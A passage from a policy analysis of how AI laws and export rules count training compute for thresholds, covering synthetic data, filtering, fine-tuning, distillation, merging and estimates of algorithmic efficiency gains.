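The European Commission gives the most detailed instructions of any regulator, and it uses two totals. For a model without systemic risk, training compute means the operations that directly contribute to updating its parameters. To test whether a model passes 10²⁵ operations, the developer must use a wider "cumulative" total, which generally includes all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. This wider total follows a recital in the AI Act that covers activities intended to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning.

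A developer counts the forward passes used to generate synthetic data, including those for text it later discards. If it generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it counts all 100, because it needed the whole set to find the ten. Data that anyone can access is exempt, even if a model generated it, because it may be impossible to tell apart from other public text. The exemption applies regardless of who made the data, so a developer could in principle reduce its total by publishing its own synthetic data. Few companies would give away valuable data for that purpose, but those that already publish theirs also get a lower total.

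The Commission also counts the compute used to train any weights that the developer merges into the model or uses as its starting point. For the K2 Team's merged model, the compute used to train all five specialist models would count.

Compute spent on failed work mostly does not count towards the threshold. The Commission exempts compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as exploratory research and failed synthetic-data experiments whose results the developer discards. Reflection's ladder of small test models would be exempt. So would a large training run that the developer abandoned, if nothing from it went into the final model. If the developer saved the parameters halfway through and restarted from there, only the compute used after that save in the abandoned run would be exempt.

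This is a sensible principle, but it can be difficult to tell a failed experiment from discarded samples. Suppose a developer generates ten batches of synthetic mathematics, each with different instructions, and keeps one. It could call the other nine failed experiments and leave them out of its compute total. The Commission could call them discarded data and count them, since the developer chose the batch it kept by comparing all ten. The computation is the same either way, so a developer that records its purpose before generating each batch will be better able to defend its classification than one that decides afterwards.

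Several other kinds of work are exempt:

- evaluations and other diagnostic tests that do not improve the model
- the training of a parent model in distillation
- the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score attempts in reinforcement learning
- the recomputation of intermediate results to save memory

Neither list mentions data filtering. Under the general rule, it should probably count when a developer uses a model to select better text, because better text improves capabilities. The exemption for auxiliary models doesn't prevent this, since it covers the compute used to train such a model, not to run it. Filtering out private or illegal material might not count, because it may not improve capabilities. A developer who uses one classifier for both purposes would have to divide the compute between them somehow. The Commission acknowledges that no list can be exhaustive,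 but filtering is common enough that it should be listed.

Reinforcement learning can bring a model close to the EU threshold. Beam's pre-training used 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the threshold. Reflection ran the model's reinforcement learning on more chips than its pre-training, and for longer. If the chips had worked at the same average rate in both stages, reinforcement learning would have added about 5.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, bringing the total to nearly 9 × 10²⁴. The true total is probably lower, because chips usually run further below their peak speed when they generate text, but it could still be much closer to the threshold than the pre-training figure.

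### Estimates from hardware and from architecture

Developers can estimate these totals from chip use or from the model's design. Either way, the Commission expects them to believe the result is accurate to within 30% and to record their assumptions. They must make a first estimate before the large pre-training run begins, then monitor their compute use afterwards in case later work takes the model over the threshold.

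A margin of 30% is wide compared with the items in dispute. An estimate of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP could mean a true value anywhere between 6.3 × 10²⁴ and 1.17 × 10²⁵, a range that includes the EU threshold. The margin is reasonable for a forecast, and it is workable in the EU system because the threshold there only creates a presumption. In the US laws the threshold decides coverage outright, but SB 53 and the FRONTIER bill specify neither an estimation method nor a margin of error.

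The two methods can give different totals even when the developer makes no mistakes, and recomputation is one reason. During training, chips store intermediate results from the forward pass for use in the backward pass. To save memory, a developer can delete these results and recalculate them when needed. Recalculating all of them adds a second forward pass for each token, which raises the total from about 6ND operations to about 8ND. An estimate based on chip usage includes the extra operations unless the developer subtracts them. An estimate based on the architecture excludes them, as the Commission's exemption requires.

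Long texts cause a larger problem for the architecture method. The Commission accepts the formula 6ND for large dense transformers, and a footnote considers a model large enough if its number of parameters is well above one twelfth of the number of tokens it reads at once. That test seems to compare the wrong quantities. A standard dense transformer with L layers of width d has about 12Ld² parameters, so a forward pass takes about 24Ld² operations per token. With n tokens of context, attention adds about 2Lnd. The ratio of the second to the first is

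2Lnd / 24Ld² = n / 12d

Attention is therefore negligible when the *width* of the network is well above n/12. For a context of 512,000 tokens, like that of the largest K2-Horizon model, n/12 is about 43,000. Every modern language model has more parameters than that and would pass the Commission's test, but a network 10,000 units wide with ordinary attention would use about four times as much compute on attention as the formula counts. The overall error is small for now because developers usually train on such long texts only briefly and often use forms of attention that need less compute. The 30% limit still applies, so a developer who trained mainly on long texts could not safely rely on the footnote.

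Both methods also need a rule for numerical precision. Chips can store numbers in 32, 16, 8 or fewer bits, and operations on shorter numbers are faster but less exact. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. The draft treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would use either the actual number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. If conversion is proportional to the number of bits, 10²⁴ operations at 32 bits would count as 2 × 10²⁴, while 10²⁴ operations at 8 bits would still count as 10²⁴ because their 16-bit equivalent is lower. The Commission's rule is simpler and gives much the same count for models trained at 16 bits or below.

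### The case for counting the whole project

Most of these rules leave out some of the work behind a model. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) argue that the rules should leave out much less. Their first principle is to count all the compute and technical costs of a project, including data curation, teacher models for distillation, and training branches that the developer tried and rejected.

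The main argument for counting more than the final run is that a developer near the threshold would otherwise have an incentive to move work into exempt stages. It could use more compute for filtering and synthetic data so that the final run needs fewer operations, or train ten versions and count only the best one. The official figure would fall even though total compute stayed the same and the model might be just as capable. If this happened often enough, the figure would no longer track capability, which is its purpose.

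Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs of under $6 million. They say that figure left out the training of DeepSeek-R1, the stronger model from which V3 learned through distillation. The case shows that a published figure can omit important work. It is weaker evidence about evasion, because DeepSeek was describing a training run rather than reporting under a law, and because Casper and colleagues did not know R1's costs and so could not measure the gap.

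Casper and colleagues would let a developer leave out the compute used to make open models and data that it got free from others, since their history is often untraceable and everyone else can use them. To prevent abuse, a regulator could still count the compute behind resources that the same developer had released recently, for example within the previous six months. Otherwise a company could publish a half-trained model, download it again and restart its compute count from zero. The Commission's exemption for public synthetic data has no such safeguard.

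The other exemption is for work that only reduces risks to society, such as removing child abuse material from training data, teaching a model to refuse criminal requests, or testing it for dangerous abilities. Counting this work would discourage it. Because companies may present ordinary improvements as safety work, the proposal would require an auditable explanation for each item. SB 53 has no such exemption and counts "any" later fine-tuning. The effect is probably small, as safety fine-tuning usually needs far less compute than pre-training.

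Four more principles deal with procedure. Developers should be able to use reasonable estimates and should have to file itemised reports. Regulators should update their thresholds and standards regularly. Compute and cost should be separate triggers, with either one enough to bring a project under the law, because a developer could keep one total low by switching between text from a model, which takes a lot of compute but is cheap, and text from human experts, which is expensive but takes no compute. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act instead required a model in their main category to exceed both thresholds, which made the laws narrower and let developers avoid them by staying under either one.

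There are good arguments against counting everything. Developers can calculate the size of a planned run in advance, but they can't predict how many runs will fail. A wide count could therefore bring a developer under a law halfway through a project it had reasonably thought was exempt. SB 53 directs California's Department of Technology to prefer definitions that are simple, that developers can apply early, and that outsiders can verify. Counting abandoned runs makes a definition more complicated and harder to apply early, and counting general research makes both problems worse. If a company discovers a better optimiser and uses it in six models, there is no obvious way to divide the compute used for the discovery among them. Casper and colleagues accept that some ambiguity here is inevitable.

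A wider count also changes which models a given threshold covers. Epoch's lists of models above 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ rest on training compute estimates by outsiders, who rarely have data on a developer's failed experiments. If legislators used such lists to choose 10²⁶ and then counted whole projects, they would cover more models than they intended. To correct for this with a higher threshold, they would need to know how much compute developers normally use outside the final run. Itemised reports would show this, which is a good reason to require them even under a law with a narrow count.

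The case for counting operations beyond the final training run is strongest for synthetic data generation and model-based filtering. Their compute is easy to log, they belong to an identifiable project, and they can directly replace operations in the final run. The case is weaker for abandoned runs, because a developer gains nothing from a failed run. However, training several full-sized candidates and picking the best is a way of improving the model, so the compute for all of them should be counted.

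### One model under each rule

A hypothetical example illustrates the differences. A developer trains a model with 300 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × (300 × 10⁹) × (30 × 10¹²) = 5.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Reinforcement learning takes another 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A second model, with 500 billion active parameters, generates 20 trillion tokens of private synthetic data. At two operations per parameter per token, this takes 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A filtering model with 50 billion parameters processes 100 trillion tokens of raw text to select the best, which takes 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer also uses 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP on large runs that it abandons.

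Pre-training and reinforcement learning total 7.4 × 10²⁵ operations. Adding synthetic data brings the total to 9.4 × 10²⁵, still below the US threshold. Adding filtering brings it to 1.04 × 10²⁶, just above the threshold. Counting everything gives 1.34 × 10²⁶.

| Rule | What counts | Total (FLOP) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois laws, narrow reading | Pre-training and reinforcement learning | 7.4 × 10²⁵ | Not covered |
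| The same laws, if synthetic data counts | As above, plus synthetic data | 9.4 × 10²⁵ | Not covered |
| FRONTIER bill | Pre-training and reinforcement learning | 7.4 × 10²⁵ | Not covered |
| Export entry 4E091 | Training, plus synthetic data if it passes the 10% test | 7.4 or 9.4 × 10²⁵, plus the generator's own training if unpublished | Depends on the generator |
| Commission guidelines | Training and synthetic data, and probably filtering | 9.4 × 10²⁵ or 1.04 × 10²⁶ | Presumed to pose systemic risk |
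| Casper and colleagues | Everything except work done only for safety | Up to 1.34 × 10²⁶ | Above 10²⁶ |

Under the state laws, the model is a frontier model only if filtering or abandoned runs count. Counting the abandoned runs would be enough even without the synthetic data, since 7.4 plus 3 is 10.4. Counting filtering would be enough only if synthetic data counted too. A developer's lawyers would therefore focus on excluding the abandoned runs, where the wording helps them most.

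The export entry produces a different result because of where the synthetic data came from. If the data passes the 10% test and its generator is unpublished, the model is at 9.4 × 10²⁵ operations without the generator's training, and needs only another 6 × 10²⁴ to reach the threshold. Training a generator with 500 billion active parameters on 2 trillion tokens, far fewer than developers now use, would add that many. The model would almost certainly need an export licence if officials were enforcing the rule, even though the entry expressly excludes filtering.

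In the EU, these disputes would not matter for this model, since its pre-training compute alone is more than five times the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. They would matter for a model that used one tenth as much compute at every stage. Its total would be 7.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for training, 9.4 × 10²⁴ with synthetic data included and 1.04 × 10²⁵ with filtering as well. Its developer would have to notify the Commission only if filtering counts, and the Commission has not said whether it does.

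## Models made from other models: fine-tuning, distillation and merging

Instead of training a model from scratch, a developer can download the weights of an existing model and fine-tune them, or merge them with the weights of another. It can also use the existing model's answers or internal signals to train a new one. Developers call this last method distillation, and they call the existing model the teacher and the new one the student. In each case, much of what the derived model can do comes from computation that someone else paid for.

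Derived models are awkward for any compute threshold. If a law counts only the compute used in the fine-tuning, distillation or merging itself, a very capable model can appear to have taken almost no compute. If it also counts the earlier training, a hobbyist who fine-tunes a downloaded frontier model in an afternoon is treated as having made a frontier model. Legislators can't ignore derived models, though, because a distilled model may inherit a frontier model's capabilities without its safeguards, as the Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) points out.

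### Fine-tuning in California and in the FRONTIER bill

California's vetoed SB 1047 had a separate threshold for fine-tuning. Under the final text, reproduced in *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a developer who used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations to fine-tune a covered model, at a computing cost above $10 million, would have created a new covered model. The cost condition would have made no difference at first, because the paper puts the price of 10²⁶ operations at more than $100 million, which implies more than $30 million for 3 × 10²⁵. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the operations threshold, but not the $10 million one.

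Below that threshold, the result was a "covered model derivative", and the original developer would have had to guard against the serious harm it might cause. The bill listed four kinds of derivative: an unmodified copy, a copy changed after training in ways other than fine-tuning, a copy fine-tuned with less compute than the threshold, and a copy combined with other software. A company that published its weights would have had to consider what strangers might do with them. That is a burden, but someone who fine-tunes a model for a few hundred dollars can't test it for catastrophic risks, while the original developer can at least find out how easily fine-tuning removes the model's safeguards.

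The fine-tuning threshold applied only if the original model was a covered model. Suppose one company published a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and another company added 4 × 10²⁵. The original fell short of 10²⁶, so the fine-tuning threshold would not have applied. The definition left open whether the second company had to add the first company's operations to its own.

SB 53 sets no separate compute threshold for fine-tuning. It adds the compute used in later fine-tuning to that of the original training run, so a small company that fine-tunes a model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations makes a frontier model. But the company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough compute to pass the threshold.

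The FRONTIER bill in the U.S. House of Representatives is less clear on this point. It defines a frontier developer as an entity that has trained a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power that meets the technical specifications" for such models, and those specifications include the original run. The definition still most naturally means that the entity must have done the computing itself. If a court disagreed, every company that fine-tuned a frontier model would have to publish a transparency report before releasing the result. Congress could add a few words to settle this, as California did.

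### The European Commission's one-third rule

Under the European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model, with a provider's legal duties, if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For an original trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the limit is 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A company that fine-tunes it with 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP therefore becomes a provider, and its model counts as having systemic risk because the original was already above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

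The one-third figure is only an indicative test of whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A recital in the AI Act limits a modifier's ordinary duties to the modification, so the modifier can add to the original documentation instead of writing its own.

If a modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the Commission sets the limit at a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² for any other. In the example above, this would lower the limit from 10²⁵ to 3.3 × 10²⁴.

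Few companies fine-tune other people's models on this scale, but reinforcement learning could change that. By a rough estimate, Beam's reinforcement learning used 5.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well above a third of its pre-training compute, which is about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If Reflection had published the pre-trained model and another company had done the reinforcement learning, that company would almost certainly have become a provider, even if the estimate is several times too high.

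The gap between a fixed threshold and a proportional one widens as models grow. For an original model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, SB 1047's fixed threshold would have been a tenth of the original compute. The Commission's proportional threshold would be 10²⁶ operations, which is the size of a frontier training run.

The proportional threshold also treats the same amount of fine-tuning differently depending on the original model's training compute. Fine-tuning with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP makes a company the provider if the original model took 10²⁵ FLOP, but not if it took 3 × 10²⁵, although the second model is probably more capable. This is because the rule assigns responsibility to whoever contributed a large part of the model, and the original provider keeps its own duties. But the rule works badly when a small amount of training adds a dangerous skill.

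Merging is hard to fit into this kind of comparison. Suppose a company averages the weights of two downloaded models, each trained with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The averaging takes minutes, so the modification could be counted as almost no compute. But the Commission's count of training compute includes the compute used to train any merged weights. If the same applies here, the modification amounts to 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, as much as the original model, and the company is a provider. The combined total of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would also exceed the systemic-risk threshold, which neither original model did. The second reading fits the Commission's counting rules better, but it could impose the AI Act's heaviest duties on someone with a single computer.

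### Private models built on public weights

Export entry 4E091, which officials have instructions not to enforce, does not control published weights. The exclusion extends to private models derived from published ones, up to a limit. A derived model loses the exclusion if

additional training operations > the higher of 2.5 × 10²⁵ and 25% of "the training 'operations' defined in Note 2"

The Bureau of Industry and Security explained that users of open models may need to fine-tune them for beneficial purposes, and that a relatively small amount of extra training should not bring the models under the controls.

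The Bureau's introduction to the rule gives the fixed number as 2 × 10²⁵, where the regulation has 2.5 × 10²⁵. The difference would matter to a company that added 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations to a published model trained with 8 × 10²⁵. The total is 1.02 × 10²⁶, just over the entry's main threshold, so the company needs the exclusion. It qualifies only under the higher number. The regulation prevails over the introduction, and 2.5 × 10²⁵ also makes more sense because it is a quarter of 10²⁶.

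The reference to Note 2 is harder to interpret, because the entry has two notes numbered 2. One defines "operations". If the formula refers to that note, the 25% presumably means a quarter of the operations used to train a model, but it is unclear whether that model is the original or the derived one. The other excludes any model trained with fewer operations than the most efficient published methods would need to match the best published model.

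For example, a company might add 4 × 10²⁵ operations to a published model that was trained with 2 × 10²⁶. If the threshold is a quarter of the operations used to train the original, it is 5 × 10²⁵, and the company's model is exempt. If the threshold is a quarter of the operations that efficient published methods would need to match the best published model, and they would need 1.2 × 10²⁶, it is 3 × 10²⁵, and the entry covers the company's model.

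The Bureau's rule for models trained abroad treats quantisation, like fine-tuning, as further training. This is unusual because quantisation normally involves no learning, but it sensibly keeps a quantised copy of a controlled model under control.

### New York's definition of distillation

Distillation can pass on useful skills with very little compute. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (November 2026) describes a project in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and had them translated. They used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. Reuters does not give the length of the examples, but even at 10,000 tokens each, one pass over them would take about

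6 × (7.2 × 10¹⁰) × (1.08 × 10⁸) ≈ 4.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

That is about 700 times less than the lowest limit in the Commission's one-third rule. Work of this size will fall below a threshold for new training compute, whatever the work adds to the model.

The New York legislature tried to solve the problem by naming the technique. The original RAISE Act defined knowledge distillation as "any supervised learning technique" that used a larger AI model, or its output, to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities". Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains that a model made by applying knowledge distillation to a frontier model was itself a frontier model if its compute cost more than $5 million.

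Large developers commonly train on synthetic data, so the definition had to separate distillation from ordinary practice, but the phrase "supervised learning" does not do this. It clearly includes fine-tuning on a teacher model's written answers. It might include pre-training on web pages that a teacher has rewritten, although engineers would call that self-supervised. It probably excludes reinforcement learning in which the teacher only grades the student's attempts, even though the student still learns from those grades.

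Comparing the sizes of the teacher and student is no more helpful. Developers of closed models seldom disclose their models' parameter counts, so an outsider often could not tell whether the teacher was larger, or whether its training had passed 10²⁶ operations and made it a frontier model. For a mixture-of-experts student, the answer could also depend on whether all parameters count or only the active ones. A student the size of Beam, with 501.3 billion parameters in total and 23.4 billion active, is larger than a dense 400-billion-parameter teacher by the first measure and far smaller by the second.

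Whether a distilled model was covered therefore depended mainly on the phrase "similar or equivalent capabilities". A developer might spend $20 million on compute to train a mid-sized model, with a tenth of the training data consisting of pages rewritten by a larger frontier model. The new model would meet the cost condition, which applied to the model as a whole and not just to the distillation. It would then count as a frontier model if it performed nearly as well as the larger model, but not if it were clearly worse. The definition did not specify which tasks to compare.

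It also set no minimum share for the teacher's output. A few thousand chatbot answers among ordinary web pages might have been enough, although the word "applying" suggests that the developer must have used the technique deliberately.

According to Hunton, the original Act applied to "large developers", which had to have spent more than $100 million in total on computing for frontier models. Burgher Gray's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) objected that the $5 million figure would catch start-ups, such as a company with $30 million in capital that spends $5 million on distillation, but that company could not have spent enough to count as a large developer. In practice the distillation test would mostly have extended the Act to smaller models from companies that were already spending heavily on large ones.

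New York removed the test in the amendments of March 2026. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* both describe the amendments as bringing the Act closer to California's law, which has no distillation test. That would be enough to explain the removal, though legislators may also have thought the definition unworkable. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. From then, a distilled model will be a frontier model in New York only if its training uses more than 10²⁶ operations, not counting the teacher's training.

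### Distillation without permission

Federal officials have been more concerned with how developers obtain a teacher model's output. In a September 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024 (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*).

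The agencies accept that distillation is "a legitimate and useful technique". They object to the scale of these campaigns, their targeting of restricted capabilities, and their use of intermediaries to get around regional restrictions and terms of use. They also call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. Reuters quotes a US official who considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but also two people familiar with Chinese developers who call it one of several factors.

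The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after DeepSeek had released the first versions of both. The agencies may have meant later versions, but the dates would still be wrong. This doesn't disprove the general accusation, but it is a reason to be cautious about the details.

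Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique at talks with the US Commerce Department in July, Reuters reports. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments. That month, China's commerce ministry said many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). After the advisory, the Chinese embassy in Washington accused the United States of hyping the concept to attack China's AI industry, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*.

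Distillation is not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to train competitors. The *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, a U.S. House bill, would penalise foreign entities involved in "model extraction attacks". The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43–0 in April, according to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*.

The Center for Data Innovation supports the bill but considers its definition of model extraction too broad, because the definition relies heavily on violations of terms of service. Companies write those terms, so the definition lets them influence what the law covers. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) questions the common assumption that distillation is a form of theft.

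A test based on permission may suit trade law, but it can't identify dangerous models. A student model trained with the consent of the teacher's developer has the same abilities as one trained on the same answers without consent. Even for trade purposes, the boundary is uncertain. Reuters reports that Chinese developers have asked their industry regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of foreign models from organised collection of training data.

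### Derived models in the FRONTIER bill's emergency orders

The FRONTIER bill (H.R. 9925) has the broadest rule on derived models. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that it was introduced on 23 July 2026 and referred to committee. The bill would allow the Secretary of Commerce to order that work on a frontier model, or its use, be suspended or restricted if that work or use presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Unless the order provides otherwise, it would also apply to any model made by changing the named model's weights, "including by fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, quantization, pruning, or merging with another model". Pruning means deleting parameters that contribute little.

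This part sets no minimum for compute, which makes sense in an emergency. The K2 Team's 23 quantised copies took little work to make, and an order that reached only the full-precision versions would achieve very little. One odd result is that a merged model that took 1% of its weights from the named model would be covered in the same way as a complete copy.

A second clause, on distillation, covers any model developed after the developer receives the order and trained "in substantial part" on the named model's "outputs, weights, or internal representations". Unlike New York's definition, it does not require the student model to be smaller or similar in ability, and the student need not be a frontier model. A spam filter trained on the named model's answers would be covered unless the Secretary made an exception. This breadth is easier to justify in a temporary order than in a permanent definition.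 A provisional order lapses after at most 45 days, and a final order after 90 days unless the Secretary renews it.

The bill does not define "substantial part", and its definition of "substantial modification" does not clarify the term. Suppose a developer trains a new model on 20 trillion tokens of ordinary text, then fine-tunes it on 20 billion tokens of worked solutions from the named model. The solutions make up 0.1% of the tokens and about the same share of the training compute, so by quantity they are not a substantial part. But they might account for most of the new model's skill at finding software vulnerabilities, and that skill might be the reason for the order.

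In this example, the developer could measure the effect of fine-tuning by testing the model before and after. If it had mixed the solutions into the pre-training data instead, it would need a second full training run to measure their effect. A numerical test, like the 10% rule for synthetic data in entry 4E091, would be much easier to apply, but it would not cover this model.

A court could reasonably go either way. The clause exists to stop a dangerous capability from reappearing in a new model, which favours a test based on effect. But a wilful violation could bring up to ten years in prison, and US courts tend to read unclear criminal provisions narrowly. It is also uncertain whether a model that was half trained when the order arrived was "developed after" it. The Secretary can avoid both questions by naming the new model in the order or adding it later, if officials know it exists.

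The emergency order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and their successors, and anyone else who has actual notice of the order and acts together with them. It would not bind someone who downloaded the weights before the order and fine-tuned them independently, even though it would apply to their model. Once a developer has published a model's weights, an order could therefore formally cover every modified copy and still leave most of them in use.

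## How much methods change what a given amount of compute produces

Better methods can make a model more capable than others trained with the same amount of compute, even without distillation. Researchers measure this effect as a compute-equivalent gain. If an old method needs 3 × 10²⁴ operations to reach some level of performance and a new one needs 10²⁴, the new method's gain is 3×. If gains are large, a law based only on operation counts will miss capable models, and the case for regulating the methods themselves is stronger.

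### Estimates of the yearly gain

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) provides the estimate that most later work starts from. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and compared how well each predicted standard collections of text. They then fitted a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's error from its number of parameters and training tokens, and added terms for the year of publication. They estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). This means it fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year, which people usually round to three.

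Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer alone improved performance as much as a 7.2-fold increase in compute would have, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7. They still attribute 60–95% of the improvement in performance to larger models and data sets, and only 5–40% to better methods. Their estimates cover only pre-training and can't separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better data.

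Later estimates are mostly higher and even less certain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many tests into a single scale of capability. Its main estimate is 6× a year, according to Ho's 2026 review for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Ho's own best guess, which includes post-training, is 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×.

The highest figure is in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. For each level of capability, it takes the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model, fits a line through them, and averages the slopes using subjective weights. Each line is fitted to only a handful of models, so one pair can distort it. Ho's review gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. Over a full year,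 that rate would reduce the compute needed by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million.

A different weakness of statistical models like the one from 2024 is that they assume all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Ho reports Parker Whitfill's criticism that, because of this assumption, the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than the estimate.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) estimates that the cost of running open models at a fixed test score falls by a factor of 3.22 a year, after adjusting for cheaper hardware. This is close to a threefold rate, but it may not be independent support for one. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a sceptical blog post from February 2026, attributes most of the fall to distillation. Small models improve because their teacher models do, and developers train those teacher models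 with more and more compute.

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) show that the effect of methods depends on which models are considered. They separated the effects of compute, release date and developer on the scores of 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Methods shared across the industry improved by 7.5× between the first and last parts of this period, or about 3.5× a year. But the compute used for the top-scoring model rose nearly 5,000-fold, and compute explained 80–90% of performance at the frontier.

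Methods mattered much more for smaller models. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a fixed low score fell 50-fold. Microsoft got about 60 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, while DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much. Some of this difference probably comes from uncounted compute. Mertens and colleagues calculated each model's compute as 6ND (six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens), which leaves out the compute used by any teacher model, and Microsoft's Phi models are a well-known example of models trained on synthetic data. Still, the largest differences in efficiency are among models far below the US threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

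### Architectures and the effect of scale

A yearly rate doesn't identify which methods produced the gain. To find out, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small transformers and changed one component at a time, such as the optimiser or the way the network represents word order. Most changes raised compute efficiency by less than 2×. They also compared a modern transformer with an LSTM, the type of network commonly used for language before 2017. All the changes together raised efficiency by 7.9×, although multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7×. A regulator therefore can't estimate a model's efficiency by multiplying the published gains for each of its methods.

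This left most of the historical improvement unexplained, so Gundlach and colleagues tested whether the gains grow with compute. They trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. Above a minimum error that no model can avoid, the error fell with compute C as follows:

Transformer: 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

The transformer's curve is steeper, so its advantage grows with compute. At equal error, the advantage grows roughly as C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or C^0.28, where C is the LSTM's compute, so it nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in C.

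Extending these curves to about 10²² operations, the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, gives a 352× efficiency gain for the early transformer. A better balance between parameters and training data, known as Chinchilla scaling, multiplies that gain by 3.7, and everything else multiplies it by 2.6. The total gain is about 3,360×, or 2.1× a year since 2012. The transformer and Chinchilla scaling account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

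This helps explain why Ho and colleagues found only a 7.2× gain for the transformer. They modelled its advantage as nearly the same at every scale, so as developers used more compute, the transformer's growing benefit looked like the result of many newer inventions.

The estimate extrapolates a long way from experiments below about 10¹⁸ operations. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% larger or smaller, the total could be anywhere from 485× to 35,860×, even with the curve fixed to the measured result at 10¹⁶. The size of the gain is therefore very uncertain, but the finding that two changes produced most of it is more reliable because it held throughout these tests.

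Even so, a legal definition that named the transformer would have the same fault as one that named AdamW, because developers use both for weak and powerful models alike.

The mixture-of-experts design is a more recent change, and Gundlach and colleagues use earlier research to put its efficiency gain at about 2×. The gain is smaller than the reduction in compute per token would suggest. *Kimi K2*, a technical report from the Chinese company Moonshot, describes a model that uses 32 billion of its 1 trillion parameters for each token. A dense model of the same size would need about 31 times as much compute per token, but it would probably be more capable as well.

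Developers are also replacing parts of the transformer. Three out of four attention layers in Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 keep a fixed-size memory and update it as the model reads, instead of comparing each token with every earlier one. Moonshot AI credits the new architecture, which also activates only 16 of 896 experts, with a gain of about 2.5× over K2. But according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, this figure also includes better data and training recipes, so the architecture's own share is unknown. K3 would be a hard case for any rule about transformers, since a quarter of its attention layers work differently from the rest.

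### Optimisers

Papers that introduce new optimisers commonly claim that these train a model 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, and one claims 3 times. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tested ten of these alternatives against AdamW on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. It tuned each optimiser's settings separately and compared only finished models, because rankings can reverse near the end of training.

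None of the alternative optimisers was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and their advantage shrank as models grew, to about 1.1× at 1.2 billion parameters. At a threefold yearly rate of progress, a 1.4× speedup equals less than four months of progress, and a 1.1× speedup equals about one month.

Much of the claimed advantage of new optimisers came from weak comparisons, because many earlier papers had used AdamW with settings from an old recipe. Wen and colleagues changed one of those settings, the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the parameters, and a small model trained twice as fast. That change, which few legislators would think of regulating, sped up training more than any new optimiser they tested.

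Which optimiser is best also depends on the set-up. Semenov and colleagues ranked two AdamW relatives, Mars and AdEMAMix, above Muon, a newer optimiser that did well in Wen and colleagues' tests. Wen and colleagues think the results differ mainly because Semenov's team used much smaller batches of data.

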